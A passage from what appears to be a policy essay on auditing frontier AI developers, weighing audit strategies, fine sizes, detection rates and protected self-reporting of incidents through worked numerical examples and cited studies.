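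Burnat and Davidson show that auditing each harm in proportion to its size is not always best. Their simulations measure how much harm remains where the auditor observes poorly. When some harms matter more than others, an auditor that anticipates the developer's response leaves 20 to 44 per cent less of this harm than one that divides its attention equally, and 13 to 20 per cent less than one that divides it by importance alone.

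The model covers a single audit and assumes that the developer responds perfectly to the announced plan. It also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the statistics or hide anything, which excludes most of the misreports discussed here. Nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond this way.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how audits affect the division of safety work between a company that provides a model and competing firms that build products with it. The provider invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each firm. It may invest less than is best for the industry because these fees give it only part of the benefit.

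An audit that makes the provider invest more may leave the final products no safer, because the firms that make them may invest less. Suppose each firm wants its product to have a safety level of 10. If the provider supplies 4, each firm adds 6. If a regulator requires the provider to supply 7, each firm adds only 3, and the total stays at 10. The requirement can still save money, because the provider does once what every firm would otherwise do separately. To make the products safer, the regulator would have to require the provider to supply more than 10.

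Larger fines for accidents raise total investment in Tsoy's model but reduce profits. Very strict requirements could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid these problems but cost public money.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly with a suitable audit and large enough fines. The results therefore describe what might happen after a regulator has solved the problem of misreporting.

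### How well does the theory fit AI developers?

Many audit models involve thousands of taxpayers or benefit claimants, while only a few companies develop frontier AI. A regulator could visit all of them, so it has less reason to pick companies at random, though it can still vary which claims it checks and when. With so few reports, it will take years to learn how often its checks succeed. Each company is also large enough to influence the rules, unlike the small claimants in Das and colleagues' model.

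An auditor who works with the same developer repeatedly gets to know its systems, but the developer also learns where the auditor looks, as the Chilean fish vendors did.

The auditor does not know g or d, and errors in the two estimates multiply. Suppose it believes that a misreport is worth between $50 million and $500 million to the firm and that its audits detect between 10 and 50 per cent of such misreports. Even if it audits every report, the total loss needed to deter misreporting could be from $100 million to $5 billion.

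The developer may not know its model's true capabilities either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the model Sol's low initial scores. The scores tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. If the test had measured a dangerous capability, an honest report of the initial scores would have understated it, and an auditor using the same settings would have repeated the error.

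*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why such surprises are likely. Developers train models to earn rewards, but they cannot specify in advance everything they want, and the resulting goals and behaviour are hard to understand. A fine cannot deter a developer from making a misstatement it does not know is false. The fine might lead the developer to test its models more carefully, but it could also encourage less testing if the law punishes only misstatements the developer knows are false.

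Large fines also put honest developers at risk. Suppose an honest developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a serious mistake in its report, and the auditor finds half of such mistakes and treats them as lies. The developer then expects to lose $15 million a year if the fine is $600 million, and $25,000 if it is $1 million. The larger fine could lead it to publish fewer and vaguer claims. The good-faith exceptions in the state laws reduce this risk, but they also let a dishonest developer prepare an excuse in advance.

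### The case for heavier fines

A maximum fine of $1 million is too low to deter a large developer from a valuable misreport at any detection rate an auditor is likely to achieve. Lawmakers can raise fines immediately, whereas better methods for detecting deception may take years to develop. A fine based on turnover also increases as the company grows.

A fine works only if there is a reasonable chance of catching the misreport. If that chance, p × d, is 0.01, a $600 million fine with forfeiture of the gain deters gains of up to about $6 million. Deterring a gain of $100 million would take a fine of $9.9 billion, almost half the turnover of the developer in the example. A fine that large would also make concealment more worthwhile and increase what a developer would pay for a lenient auditor.

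This objection is weaker for claims that an auditor can easily check, such as a test score it can reproduce. For these claims, the state maximum fines are the main obstacle to deterrence, and raising them would help. For a hidden incident or a specially prepared model, a higher fine may do little to deter misreporting until detection improves.

### The case for access, varied checks and protected self-reporting

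Access to logs, staff and the inner workings of models can help auditors detect misreports that a simple test would miss. Varied checks make it harder for a developer to switch to another form of misreporting, especially if the auditor directs more checks at the forms that are hard to detect, as the equalising rule requires. The Gujarat experiment suggests that better detection can reduce violations where serious penalties already exist.

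However, finding a misreport does not deter a developer that loses little when caught. If a caught developer forfeits its gain and pays a $1 million fine, raising p × d from 0.1 to 0.5 deters only misreports that would gain it up to $1 million. Most firms in Ecuador ignored the tax authority's notices for the same reason. To deter misreporting, better access therefore has to be combined with a substantial penalty or a public finding that damages the developer's reputation.

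Self-reporting matters most for incidents that only the developer can see. A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

cost of reporting ≤ chance that others discover it × loss if they do.

If a developer that hides an incident has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and fined $600 million, it will report the incident as long as reporting costs less than $30 million. With a fine of $1 million, the limit is $50,000. A heavy fine can thus encourage self-reporting if it applies to hiding the incident rather than to the incident itself.

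Reporting can hurt a developer even without a fine. After OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach, it faced public criticism and a parliamentary inquiry. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce would also consider whether a criminal offence had occurred. If a developer reports promptly, a law could exempt it from additional penalties but still make it pay for the damage.

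Critics could reply that protection weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, because developers lose less when one occurs. A developer might also report minor incidents to gain trust while hiding serious ones. The regulator could limit protection to complete and prompt reports, but it would then need to find out what the developer left out and when the developer learned of each incident.

A duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency's record under Australia's rules for reporting data breaches. Services Australia reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach.

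Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform those affected even with only partial information, and the company said it would welcome mandatory reporting. A short deadline for a first, incomplete notice and a longer one for a full account would fit this approach. The government would also need a staffed channel for these notices, since OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.
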